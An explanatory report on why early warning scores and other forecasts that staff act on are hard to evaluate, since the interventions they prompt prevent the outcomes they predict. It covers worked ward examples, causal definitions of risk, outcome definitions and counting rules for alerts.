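# Evaluating Forecasts That Staff Act On: Early Warning Scores, Capacity Forecasts and the Outcomes They Prevent

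## How acting on a forecast changes the outcome it predicted

Many hospital wards use software to identify patients at risk of deterioration while there is still time to help them. Deterioration means worsening towards death, cardiac arrest or emergency transfer to intensive care. The software ranks patients by this risk using an early warning score, calculated from vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and sometimes from other records. When a score crosses a set threshold, the software alerts staff, who respond, perhaps with a bedside review or antibiotics. Managers act on demand forecasts in a similar way, postponing planned surgery if next week looks likely to bring more patients than beds. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) cites infrastructure maintenance and education support as other fields where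 people use predictions to decide where to intervene.

Forecasts such as early warning scores are meant to help staff prevent the outcomes they predict, which makes them hard to evaluate. A rain forecast can be checked against the weather because people's responses to it don't affect whether it rains. But if staff act on a ward score and prevent the predicted outcome, the hospital's records contain a warning followed by an uneventful night, just as they would after a false alarm.

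### A ward with 1,000 patients

A made-up example illustrates the size of the problem. A score flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients. At first, the hospital computes the scores but shows them to nobody, so every patient gets usual care, meaning the care given when staff see no alert. Deterioration occurs in 40 of the 100 flagged patients and 10 of the other 900.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flagged beforehand. Here the score flagged 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorated, so sensitivity is 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who went on to have the outcome, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Ranking patients at random would give an AUC of 0.5. If the score is treated as a yes-or-no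 flag and ties count as half, the AUC on this ward is 0.87. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If the software gave each flagged patient a 40% chance of deteriorating and everyone else a chance of about 1%, its calibration was excellent, because 40 of the 100 flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 deteriorated.

Suppose the hospital now switches the alerts on, and the response prevents half of the deteriorations among flagged patients but changes nothing for anyone else. Then 20 flagged and 10 unflagged patients deteriorate. Sensitivity drops to 67% and positive predictive value to 20%, and the 40% forecasts look twice as high as they should be. If the response prevents all 40 cases, the alerts have done even more good, but sensitivity and positive predictive value both fall to zero, and the AUC falls to 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from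 chance.

Next, imagine a poorer score on a ward with fewer patients in danger. It also flags 100 of 1,000 patients, but under usual care only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate, along with 10 of the others. Staff respond to every alert with something that has no effect, so the records still show 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 10 among the others.

| | Strong score, usual care | Strong score, response prevents half | Strong score, response prevents all | Weak score, useless response |
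|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate (of 100) | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate (of 900) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Deteriorations prevented | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

The same records could therefore come from a strong score and a half-effective response that kept 20 people from deteriorating, or from a weak score and 100 responses that helped nobody. An evaluator who has only the alerts and the outcomes cannot tell which happened. More data of the same kind would not settle the question, because the percentages would be the same even with a million patients.

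Chen and colleagues write ω for a patient's probability of the outcome without the intervention, and τ for the change the intervention makes to it. Averaged over the flagged patients, ω is 0.40 and τ is −0.20 with the strong score, while ω is 0.20 and τ is 0 with the weak score. Once every flagged patient gets the response, the hospital can observe only the sum, which is 0.20 either way. Any ω from 0.20 up to 1 fits the records if the response lowered the risk by the right amount, and an ω below 0.20 fits them if the response did harm. The hospital could look up how many patients deteriorated in the year before the alerts, which would be 50 per 1,000 if the score is strong and 30 if it is weak. That would distinguish the two cases only if the patients and the rest of their care have stayed the same, which is a lot to assume over a year on a busy ward.

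Statisticians describe this gap using potential outcomes. Each patient has two, the outcome with the response and the outcome without it, and only one of them happens. If the response harms nobody, the 100 patients flagged by the strong score and given the half-effective response consist of 60 who would stay well either way, 20 who deteriorate despite the response, and 20 whom the response rescues. With the weak score, 80 would stay well either way, 20 deteriorate, and nobody is rescued. An evaluator wants to know whether the score picked out patients with a high usual-care risk, which is the probability of the outcome if staff see no alert. But a rescued patient's chart looks much like that of a patient who was never in danger.

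Chen and colleagues use "outcome bias" for the error that results when an intervention changes the outcomes used to check the forecast. Excluding the treated patients from the analysis introduces selection bias instead, because staff did not choose at random whom to treat. On the example ward, every flagged patient got the response, so excluding them leaves 900 unflagged patients, and evaluators cannot estimate the score's sensitivity from that group alone.

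Even if evaluators knew that the alerts had halved deterioration among flagged patients, they would not know how. An alert helps a patient only if it goes out, someone reads it in time, that person acts on it, and the action works. Staff may have answered every alert with a treatment that works half the time, or half the alerts with a treatment that always works. A ward in the first situation needs a better treatment, while one in the second needs more nurses. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, similarly criticize the c statistic (also called the AUC) because it does not account for where an algorithm fits into clinicians' work or how it affects patient outcomes and costs. They instead simulate a clinician who uses the model to select patients over time.

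### Why effective alerts seem to wear out

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the more effectively a model and its attached interventions improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade when hospitals monitor its accuracy. A model learns that certain signs, such as fast breathing, tend to precede deterioration. Once staff treat patients who show those signs, the association that the model relies on weakens. They add that refitting the model to the new data may not always be the best answer, and would prefer models that represent the interventions as well as the outcome.

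In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that predicts low blood pressure within the next six hours in ward patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians who see a high risk give fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the patients' blood pressure does not fall. When someone later compares forecasts with outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the most successful interventions may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues worry that clinicians will lose trust in the model and stop using it even though it is helping patients.

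This report calls this effect the *prevention paradox in prediction*. The better the response to a forecast works, the worse the forecast looks in the records. How much worse it looks depends on which patients receive the help. If the alerts led the ward to hire more nurses, and the extra care halved deterioration among both flagged and unflagged patients, the records would show 20 flagged and 5 unflagged cases. Positive predictive value would still fall to 20%, but sensitivity would stay at 80%.

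A decaying score is not necessarily a sign of success, because models also decay for other reasons. Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, list changes in patient populations, standards of care and measurement procedures alongside the effect of acting on the model. Balcarcel and colleagues come close to treating decay as success when they suggest that, where clinicians reliably follow a model's recommendations, poor measured performance could signal success and warrant wider use. Reliable follow-through rules out the possibility that nobody acted on the alerts, but it does not distinguish the two worlds of the example, because the staff with the weak score also answered every alert.

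### Three ideas with similar names

"Prevention paradox" had a meaning in epidemiology before concerns about alerts arose. Geoffrey Rose used it to describe how a preventive measure can bring great benefit to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. For example, most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it. The paradox arises because many people at low risk can account for a large share of cases, which Rose illustrated with births of babies with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 each ran a small risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and so about half of the cases. Rose's paradox is about how benefit is spread over people, and it doesn't depend on a forecast failing or a record being misleading.

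Ward alerts are an example of what Rose called the "high-risk" strategy, which finds the people in most danger and treats them, in contrast to population-wide prevention. The benefit to each patient can then be large. In the example with the strong score and the half-effective response, one flagged patient in five avoids a deterioration.

The preparedness paradox occurs when people prepare for a danger, the preparation works, and they take the absence of harm as proof that there was never much danger. For example, once a vaccine has made a disease rare, some parents see little reason to have their children vaccinated. *The paradox of prevention* (Chapman, 2001) uses its title phrase for a related problem. Patients send gifts and letters of thanks to the clinicians who treat them, but no one thanks a road safety committee for an injury that did not happen.

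A forecast is self-defeating if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely, whether or not anyone draws a wrong conclusion from the result. The ward score in the example is self-defeating if the response prevents even one case. A manager who sees the 20% positive predictive value, decides that the flagged patients were mostly fine and switches the alerts off has also fallen for the preparedness paradox. An evaluator who knows that the forecast is self-defeating can avoid that mistake, but still does not know how many cases the alerts prevented.

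### Self-defeating forecasts in social science

Sociologists and economists recognised this problem long before hospitals had software. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour of its insolvency and all withdraw their money at once. Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote, calling a prediction that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true a "suicidal prophecy". Merton thought both kinds were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Self-fulfilling forecasts also occur in medicine, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows that some can harm patients while still ranking them well.

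In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a published prediction can, under certain conditions, still be correct after people react to it. For example, let *p* be the number of flagged patients that a hospital announces will deteriorate, and R(*p*) the number who do so after staff have reacted. Suppose staff try harder when the announced number is larger, so that R(*p*) = 40 − *p*. If the hospital announces 40, no patients deteriorate, and if it announces 10, 30 do. But if it announces 20, staff prevent 20 cases and the other 20 patients deteriorate, as predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a self-consistent number exists whenever the predicted quantity lies between finite bounds and the reaction changes continuously with the announcement.

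Alerts, however, work by thresholds, so the staff response can change abruptly. Suppose staff do nothing when the published forecast is below 30 cases, and 40 cases follow. When the forecast is 30 or more, they make a full effort and only 10 cases follow. No forecast the hospital could publish would then come true. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, makes the same objection using shop prices, where buyers will pay $39.99 but not $40. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returns to this theorem from the perspective of performative prediction, the study in machine learning of forecasts that change what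 they forecast.

The self-consistent forecast of 20 would be accurate, but it would be of little use to a nurse deciding whether the flagged patients need help. That decision depends on how many would deteriorate if nobody came, which is 40.

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck examined what makes a forecast self-defeating, using the stock example of a wheat forecast. An economist predicts a glut and a fall in price, growers believe it and plant something else, and the glut never arrives. Buck's definition requires that the prediction's truth depend on whether the forecaster made it public, and that people believed it and acted on it. It also requires something abnormal, or at least unexpected, about the publication or its consequences. That last condition would exclude ward alerts, since everyone involved expects staff to react and the hospital bought the software for that reason.

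Harel drops the condition about the unexpected and extends the definition beyond social science. Conservationists acted on forecasts that the snow leopard would die out, and by 2017 the species was no longer classed as endangered, though the animals themselves had not reacted to the forecasts. Similarly, on a ward, the staff read the forecast but the outcome it predicts is the patient's. Harel's definition needs adjusting for this setting because it covers predictions that are either true or false, and a single patient's outcome cannot falsify a forecast of 40% risk. A looser version, which Harel credits to the philosopher Matthew Kopec, requires only that publishing the forecast change the probability of the event. This version fits an early warning score.

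Buck's definition compares what happened with what would have happened had the forecast stayed private, but Harel objects that no scientist can measure what would have happened. Harel instead compares two periods, requiring that a theory's predictions were true before people believed them and false afterwards, and that people's reaction was enough to make them false. This check is useful on a ward because it shows that a score whose positive predictive value fell from 40% to 20% after its alerts went live was not weak from the start. But to show that the staff's reaction accounts for the fall, an evaluator still needs some estimate of what would have happened without it, which is the comparison Harel hoped to avoid. A ward that began admitting healthier patients in the month its alerts went live could show the same fall even if the staff's response had no effect.

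## Stating what the forecast predicts and what counts as the outcome

A 30% risk of deterioration means little unless the score's developers state what care they assume the patient will receive and what they count as deterioration. If they don't specify both, an evaluator can't later estimate what would have happened without the alerts, because it isn't clear what the score was predicting.

### Three risks for the same patient

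Suppose 100 ward patients share the same readings. If nobody treated them, 50 would deteriorate within a day, and if staff treated all of them immediately, 10 would. Without software, nurses notice and treat half of them, chosen at random for simplicity. Then 25 of the 50 untreated patients deteriorate and 5 of the 50 treated ones, 30 in all. With alerts, staff treat 90 of the 100, and 14 deteriorate (9 of the 90 treated and 5 of the 10 untreated).

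So 50%, 30%, 14% and 10% are all correct answers to the question of how much danger these patients are in. Write X for the data that go into the score, Y = 1 for deterioration within a day, and Y(a) for the potential outcome if staff do a. A forecast can aim at any of three quantities:

- Recorded-care risk, P(Y = 1 | X = x), is the share of patients with readings x who deteriorated in the training records, under whatever care they happened to get. Here it is 30% if the records date from before the alerts and 14% if they date from after.
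- Usual-care risk, P(Y(no alert) = 1 | X = x), is 30% whichever records the developers have.
- Risk under a named action, P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x), is 50% if a means withholding treatment and 10% if a means treating at once.

A model fitted in the ordinary way estimates patients' risk under the care recorded in its data. This equals their risk under usual care only if the records predate the alerts and the ward still works as it did then.

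Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*) which decisions each kind of number can support. Recorded-care risk, which they call risk "under current care", holds only while treatment continues as before. Staff can use it to tell a family what to expect, or to estimate how many patients will probably need a higher level of care, but it is a poor guide to changing anyone's treatment. If the risk is high, more aggressive treatment is by definition not current care, so the forecast does not cover it. If the risk is low, the patient may be safe only because similar patients got good treatment, and withdrawing it could do harm.

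Staff deciding on a treatment want to know the patient's risk with it and without it. Estimating risk under each option is called *prediction under interventions*. Sometimes one estimate is enough. A patient whose untreated risk is very low needs no treatment, however well it works, and a patient whose outlook is poor even with treatment may reasonably decline it.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed* that a model that triggers alerts should first estimate the "treatment-naïve" risk, which is the risk if staff do not intervene, and can then forecast the risk under each possible action. They were replying to Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, whose proposal to model interventions they thought insufficient without explicit causal methods.

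On a ward, though, "do not intervene" could mean the 50% risk without treatment or the 30% risk under usual care. A doctor and patient can choose not to start a statin, but no hospital would adopt a policy of leaving visibly sick inpatients alone. Without an alert, the nurses would still watch their patients and treat some of them, so the 30% risk is the relevant one for deciding whether an alert is worth sending. Treatment lowers risk by 40 points in this example, but the alerts lower it by only 16, since the nurses were already treating half of the patients.

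Usual-care risk depends on the care a ward provides, so an estimate from one ward may be wrong on another. On a better-staffed ward where nurses notice 80 of the 100 patients, the usual-care risk for the same readings is 18%, and a score calibrated on the old ward would overstate the risk by two thirds. The untreated risk of 50% would still apply if the patients and the treatment are alike. Usual-care risk also can't show whether the response works, because a dying patient whom nothing will save can score as high as one whom antibiotics would cure.

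*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) shows how far apart these numbers can be in real data. The study followed 2,045 Dutch patients from the start of dialysis, with death as the outcome and a kidney transplant as the treatment. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the ten-year risk of death was 43% with transplants allocated as they actually were. It would have been 59–62%, depending on the estimation method, if nobody had received a transplant. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was 34%, and the chance of either dying or getting one was 95%.

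They also cite a review of 16 models of time to death on dialysis. For five of the models, follow-up ended at transplant without explanation, which amounts to estimating the risk without transplants. For five others, the handling of transplants was not reported. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that using such models to decide whom to treat implicitly assumes that the quoted risk is the risk without treatment.

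### Treatment hidden in the training records

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

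The rule was right as an estimate of risk under the care patients actually received. Deciding whom to admit required the probability that a patient with asthma would die if sent home, P(Y(sent home) = 1 | asthma), which was much higher. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had survived too.

The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method with one visible weight per input. The team gave up the networks because nobody could inspect them for harmful patterns. If the rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks surely did too, and they might have contained others like it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked low-risk because they got aggressive care. With logistic regression, the team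 could find the asthma weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. That fixes the direction, but the size of the correction is a guess, because if nearly every asthma patient got intensive care, the records contain almost no evidence about what happens without it. Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which requires the data to include some untreated patients of every kind. Recoding the asthma patients as deaths would be worse, because the model would then be trained to predict intensive care as if it were death.

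The problem continued after the 1990s. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) examined three decades of intensive care records from one hospital. Throughout that period, patients with severely raised blood sodium, above 155 units, had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Staff gave more fluids and electrolytes once sodium passed 150. Staff who relied on a model fitted to these records would pay less attention to the patients whom treatment was keeping alive.

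Adding treatment to a model's inputs and setting it to "no" does not reliably give a patient's risk without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives 15%, or 11% with the medication set to "no". The estimate is higher with medication because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which PREDICT does not include, not because the drugs cause heart disease. Fitting the model only to people off the medication would give about 11% again, for the same reason. An evaluator can correct for differences between treated and untreated people with weighting methods, but only if the records contain the reasons for treatment.

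### Fixing the time and the alternative

Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, ask developers to settle five things before they fit a model: which patients, the moment of use, the options for action, the outcome and its time limit, and the predictors. They focus mainly on decisions that staff revisit. In their example, staff consult a model every hour during a high-risk labour. "The risk under vaginal delivery" could mean the risk if staff continue with vaginal delivery whatever happens, or the risk if they continue for the next hour and can still choose a caesarean afterwards. The second meaning is closer to the decision staff make, but predictions of that risk hold only where staff would make the later decisions much as they did in the training data.

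"No alert" has the same ambiguity. If a ward score updates every four hours, the usual-care risk at noon could be the risk if staff see no alert at noon, or the risk if they see none until noon the next day. Under the first definition, an alert at four o'clock may still prompt staff to rescue the patient, which lowers the noon risk. Comparing the ward with one that doesn't have the software requires the second. Earlier alerts matter too, because a patient whom staff reviewed at eight o'clock can have a different risk at noon from an unreviewed patient with the same readings.

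A usable statement for the ward might therefore define the forecast as the probability that an adult inpatient who has not yet deteriorated will die, have a cardiac arrest or go to intensive care as an emergency within 24 hours of this reading, given the readings and treatments so far. The statement would also specify that this is the probability if staff see no alert from this score during those 24 hours and otherwise work as they did in the year before launch. These details make the wording clumsy, but each one rules out a misreading.

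### Outcomes that staff decide

Many early warning scores use emergency transfer to intensive care as the outcome because hospital systems log every transfer. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), which describes a recent score, counts any death on the ward or direct transfer from ward to intensive care within 24 hours. But a transfer is a decision, and it depends on the patient's own directives about care, the clinician's opinion, local rules for escalation, and whether intensive care has room (Malycha, Andersen and colleagues, 2022, *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*). The local rules often include an early warning score, so an alert can cause a transfer that then counts as a correct prediction.

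Under usual care, 40 of the 100 patients flagged by the strong score from the first section deteriorate. Suppose the response to the alerts prevents 20 of these deteriorations, but nervous doctors also move 20 other flagged patients to intensive care because of the alerts, though they would have been fine on the ward. The records still show 40 events among 100 flagged patients, so positive predictive value stays at 40% and reflects neither the 20 rescues nor the 20 unnecessary transfers. Conversely, when intensive care is full, a patient who needed a bed and didn't get one counts as a false alarm.

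Death depends much less on how the outcome is defined, and nobody disputes when it happened. But Malycha and colleagues note that death and cardiac arrest are often very late markers of deterioration, and that arrests are rare even in large datasets. Deaths are uncommon too, at about 6% of admissions between 2015 and 2019 on the Nottingham respiratory wards described below, and presumably far fewer on a ward for planned surgery. Some patients who die had agreed with their doctors not to have intensive treatment, and a score is credited for flagging them even though no alert could have helped. The prevention paradox also still applies when only deaths are counted.

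A compromise is to count a transfer only if the patient turned out to need intensive care. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*. A transfer counted if, within 12 hours, the child died, received drugs to support the circulation, or needed a breathing tube or new breathing support through a mask. They left out children with do-not-resuscitate orders. Of 72,419 ward stays, 816 (1.1%) met the definition.

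This removes most precautionary transfers, but it may also remove some successes. A child whose early treatment in intensive care made a breathing tube unnecessary looks the same as a child who never needed to go. Tweedy and colleagues excluded both kinds of children from the main analysis and added them back in a secondary one. An evaluator of live alerts should insist on that secondary analysis, since earlier transfer is a main purpose of alerts.

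### Counting treatment as part of the outcome

Another way to include the rescued patients is to count the treatment itself as an event. In van Geloven and colleagues' dialysis paper, this is the composite risk, P(min(T, V) ≤ t), where T is the time to the outcome, V the time to treatment and t the forecast horizon. They think this is reasonable when the treatment very likely prevented an imminent event, as when surgeons reopen a blocked heart artery before a heart attack. Forecasters of hospital demand do something similar when they include cancelled operations in the number of beds needed.

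Counting a treatment as the outcome can become circular on a ward with live alerts, because the alert can prompt the treatment. If a score flagged 100 patients at random and staff gave antibiotics to all of them, counting antibiotics as the outcome would give the score a positive predictive value of 100%.

Sepsis scores come close to this. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) uses a common definition, under which sepsis begins once staff have ordered both a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and a short bedside score of organ function has worsened by two points. A sepsis alert is meant to prompt those two orders, so it can directly affect every part of the definition except the bedside score.

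*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tests a related suspicion, that such a model mostly picks up on clinicians who are already worried, by keeping only the predictions made before staff acted. Excluding predictions made after the orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics reduced the AUC slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. Excluding those made after the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect serious illness, reduced it to 0.75 under the definition described above. This is a sensible check on a model whose predictions nobody has seen, but it doesn't help once alerts are live, because an alert that prompts an order comes before the order and so is kept.

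*Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* (Gonem, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) used records of 31,590 admissions under respiratory medicine in Nottingham. A consultant and a senior trainee read the notes of 1,100 of these admissions and marked each "clinically significant deterioration", meaning a specific event that required a change in treatment. They worked from a fixed list of events and treatments, which the lead investigator settled after a trial run of 50 cases, and reviewed ten cases together to agree on an approach. Since the definition requires an event as well as a treatment, antibiotics that a doctor starts just because of an alert shouldn't count. But the definition also excludes any deterioration that nobody noticed or treated.

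One study compared a new score, which takes account of trends in the readings, with NEWS-2, the standard British score. For clinician-defined deterioration within four hours, the AUC was 0.877 for the new score and 0.829 for NEWS-2. For death or intensive care within 24 hours, the AUCs were 0.906 and 0.857. The new score's AUC was about 0.05 higher for both outcomes, so the choice of outcome didn't change the ranking. But both scores' AUCs were about 0.03 lower for clinician-defined deterioration, which is what the scores are meant to predict, though the patients and time windows also differed.

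The weak point is how the researchers selected the 1,100 cases. To find enough events, they chose admissions in which NEWS-2 reached 10 or more, the patient died or went to intensive care, or the patient had a very slow heart rate. They accept that predictive values from this sample don't apply to ordinary patients, but hold that sensitivity and specificity do. That seems too optimistic, because the sample would usually leave out patients who deteriorated at a modest score, were treated on the ward and recovered. NEWS-2 is most likely to miss these patients, so its measured sensitivity, 88% at a threshold of 5, is probably too high.

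Reading notes is slow, and Gonem and colleagues suggest that prescribing data, reports from ward staff or automated reading of records could replace it. Using prescribing data alone would bring back the circularity.

### Records to keep from the first day

At Nottingham, ward nurses and hospital coordinators reviewed out-of-hours alerts and could stand them down, and nurses could call a doctor to a patient who had triggered none. A log of alerts therefore doesn't show who got a response, and nobody can reliably reconstruct that a year later. From the day the software starts computing scores, the hospital should store:

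- Every score, with its time, the inputs as they stood at that moment and the version of the model. This includes scores below the threshold, without which nobody can calculate sensitivity.
- Whether the software showed the score or alert to anyone. Outages and muted alerts are worth logging carefully, because they produce patients who would have had an alert and didn't.
- Who received it, and when they opened it.
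- What staff did and when, including a decision to do nothing. Van Geloven and colleagues ask for the start and stop of each treatment and for the factors that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A tick-box for "I was already worried about this patient" would help to separate the effect of the alert from what the nurse would have done anyway.
- Limits on the response, such as care directives and the number of free intensive care beds.
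- Any other alert or score in force at the time. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a researcher, Dr. Vaid, urges hospitals to track everyone whom a model's predictions affect, because one model in use can disrupt others. The Nottingham comparison may be a case in point. Staff there acted on NEWS-2 alerts, while nobody on the wards saw the new score. Any deterioration that a NEWS-2 alert helped to prevent went down as a NEWS-2 false alarm, so part of the new score's lead may come from the old score's success.

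## Testing a forecast before its alerts reach staff

Until a hospital switches its alerts on, staff can't act on the forecast, so patients deteriorate at the rate they would under usual care. During this period, an evaluator can compute the score on past records or run the software silently, storing scores for live cases without showing them to staff. Both methods show which patients the score would have flagged and how many of them deteriorated, but not what responding to the alerts would have achieved.

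### The most that alerts could prevent

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, worked out what can be inferred about benefit from a score's accuracy on records of care given without alerts. They start with a score calculated once per patient, such as a newborn's risk of sepsis in the coming week. A true positive is a patient whom the score would have flagged and who later had the outcome.

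On the ward in the first section, the strong score flagged 100 patients, of whom 40 deteriorated under usual care (the true positives). With live alerts, a perfect response would have prevented those 40 deteriorations, but not the 10 among unflagged patients, who would have triggered no alert. The number of true positives is therefore an upper bound on the outcomes that alerts could prevent, however much the effect of the response varies between patients. The bound assumes that alerts change nothing for unflagged patients, so it could fail if the alerts led the hospital to hire more nurses, who might also help those patients.

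To get from the bound to an estimate, let f(X) be 1 if the score flags a patient with data X and 0 if it doesn't. Y(1) and Y(0) are the patient's potential outcomes with and without the response. With alerts on, the expected number of outcomes per patient is

E[Y(0)] + E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) f(X)].

The first term is the usual-care rate, which the records show. The second is the change that the alerts make, and the records can't show it because they contain no Y(1). Schuler and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the response multiplies every patient's risk by the same risk ratio, ρ. The second term then equals −(1 − ρ) E[Y(0) f(X)], and E[Y(0) f(X)] is the share of patients in the records who were true positives. So

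prevented outcomes = (1 − ρ) × true positives.

If the response halves the risk, 40 true positives mean 20 prevented deteriorations, as in the first section. Setting ρ to 0 gives the upper bound again. Under this assumption, an evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to compare two scores that trigger the same response, because the score with more true positives prevents more outcomes.

The comparison is unreliable if the response helps some patients more than others. Suppose 200 patients are going to deteriorate. The response would prevent deterioration in 60 of the 100 with early infections, but in only 10 of the other 100, who are much sicker. One score flags the first group, a second score flags the other, and both raise the same number of false alarms. Both scores have a sensitivity of 50% and the same positive predictive value, so they look equally good in records without alerts, but the first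 would prevent 60 deteriorations and the second 10. This situation is probably common, because the patients with the most extreme readings are the easiest to flag and often the hardest to save. Clinicians could read the notes of a sample of true positives and judge whether earlier treatment might have helped. Their judgments would reveal a large difference between scores, though they would be opinions rather than measurements.

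### Counting alerts from a score that updates every hour

Most ward scores update throughout a patient's stay, and evaluators then have to decide what counts as one case. Schuler and colleagues compared three ways of counting, using the Advance Alert Monitor of Kaiser Permanente, a US health system. Every hour, the monitor estimates each inpatient's risk of deterioration within the next 12 hours. The researchers worked out which alerts would have fired in a large set of past stays. At a threshold of 3% risk, they got these figures:

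| Way of counting | Alerts | True positives | Alerts per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time point | 656,134 | 38,164 | 17.2 |
| One fixed time (4 hours after admission) | 19,859 | 1,165 | 17.0 |
| First alert only | 85,388 | 9,798 | 8.7 |

Counting every time point treats each hourly score as a separate case. An alert is a true positive if the patient deteriorates within 12 hours, so a patient who scores high for the 12 hours before an emergency transfer adds 12 true positives. The 38,164 is therefore not the number of patients who could be rescued. The alert count estimates how many alerts would fire if alerts had no effect on patients. It does not carry over to live use, where an alert can lead to treatment that changes later readings and therefore later alerts.

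Counting at one fixed time uses only the score at that moment and any deterioration afterwards. It gives the right bound for a hospital that would check scores only once, four hours after admission, but it does not estimate the workload or the benefit of a system that runs all day.

The first-alert count includes each stay once. A stay is a true positive if the score ever crossed the threshold and the patient deteriorated at any time after that. Schuler and colleagues recommend this count because no alert can change a patient's course before the first one, so the records up to that point match what would happen with live software. The number of first alerts is therefore an unbiased estimate of how many patients staff would get an alert for. Staff might have prevented any outcome that followed a first alert, so 9,798 is an upper bound.

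The bound helps in deciding whether alerts are worth pursuing. A perfect response to the Advance Alert Monitor would have prevented at most one deterioration for every 8.7 patients flagged, and a response that halved the risk would have prevented one for every 17. Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% flags about 24 more patients for each extra true positive, and lowering it from 2% to 1% flags about 40 more.

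The first-alert count, an estimate of the most outcomes that alerts could prevent, is much less useful for choosing between thresholds when the response has to come early. In Schuler and colleagues' simulated trial, each patient is a point on a line, pushed steadily to the right and also moved at random, and has the outcome if the point crosses a mark. Treatment pushes the point hard to the left, but comes too late if the point is already moving fast. At a risk threshold of 0.2, the first-alert count was 702 true positives, and live alerts prevented 606 outcomes. At 0.4, the count was 348, and live alerts prevented only 74. Raising the threshold halved the count but removed seven eighths of the benefit, because the later alerts came too late to help. At 0.8, live alerts prevented 27 outcomes although the estimated maximum was 13, an error that can arise by chance when the numbers are small.

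Counting by patient can also understate how many alerts staff would have to read. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compared counting by patient with counting by prediction for a sepsis model running silently at Tufts Medicine in Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts per true one was 6 by patient and 24 by prediction. The count by patient used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, rather than each patient's first alert. Nobody could apply that rule to a live patient, because it depends on knowing when sepsis will begin. It also leaves out any false alarm that a sepsis patient set off before those eight hours.

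The first-alert count avoids both faults because it applies the same rule to every patient, but it still does not capture the full workload. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model at four US health systems, using the first score over the threshold in each stay. Positive predictive value was 13–26% per stay, but 2–5% per prediction when only sepsis within the next 4 or 12 hours counted. Alerts were live at these sites, so neither range is a clean estimate of accuracy under usual care, but the difference between them comes from the method of counting. An evaluator needs the first-alert count to bound the benefit, and a separate count of all alerts, under the hospital's planned rule for muting repeats, to measure the workload.

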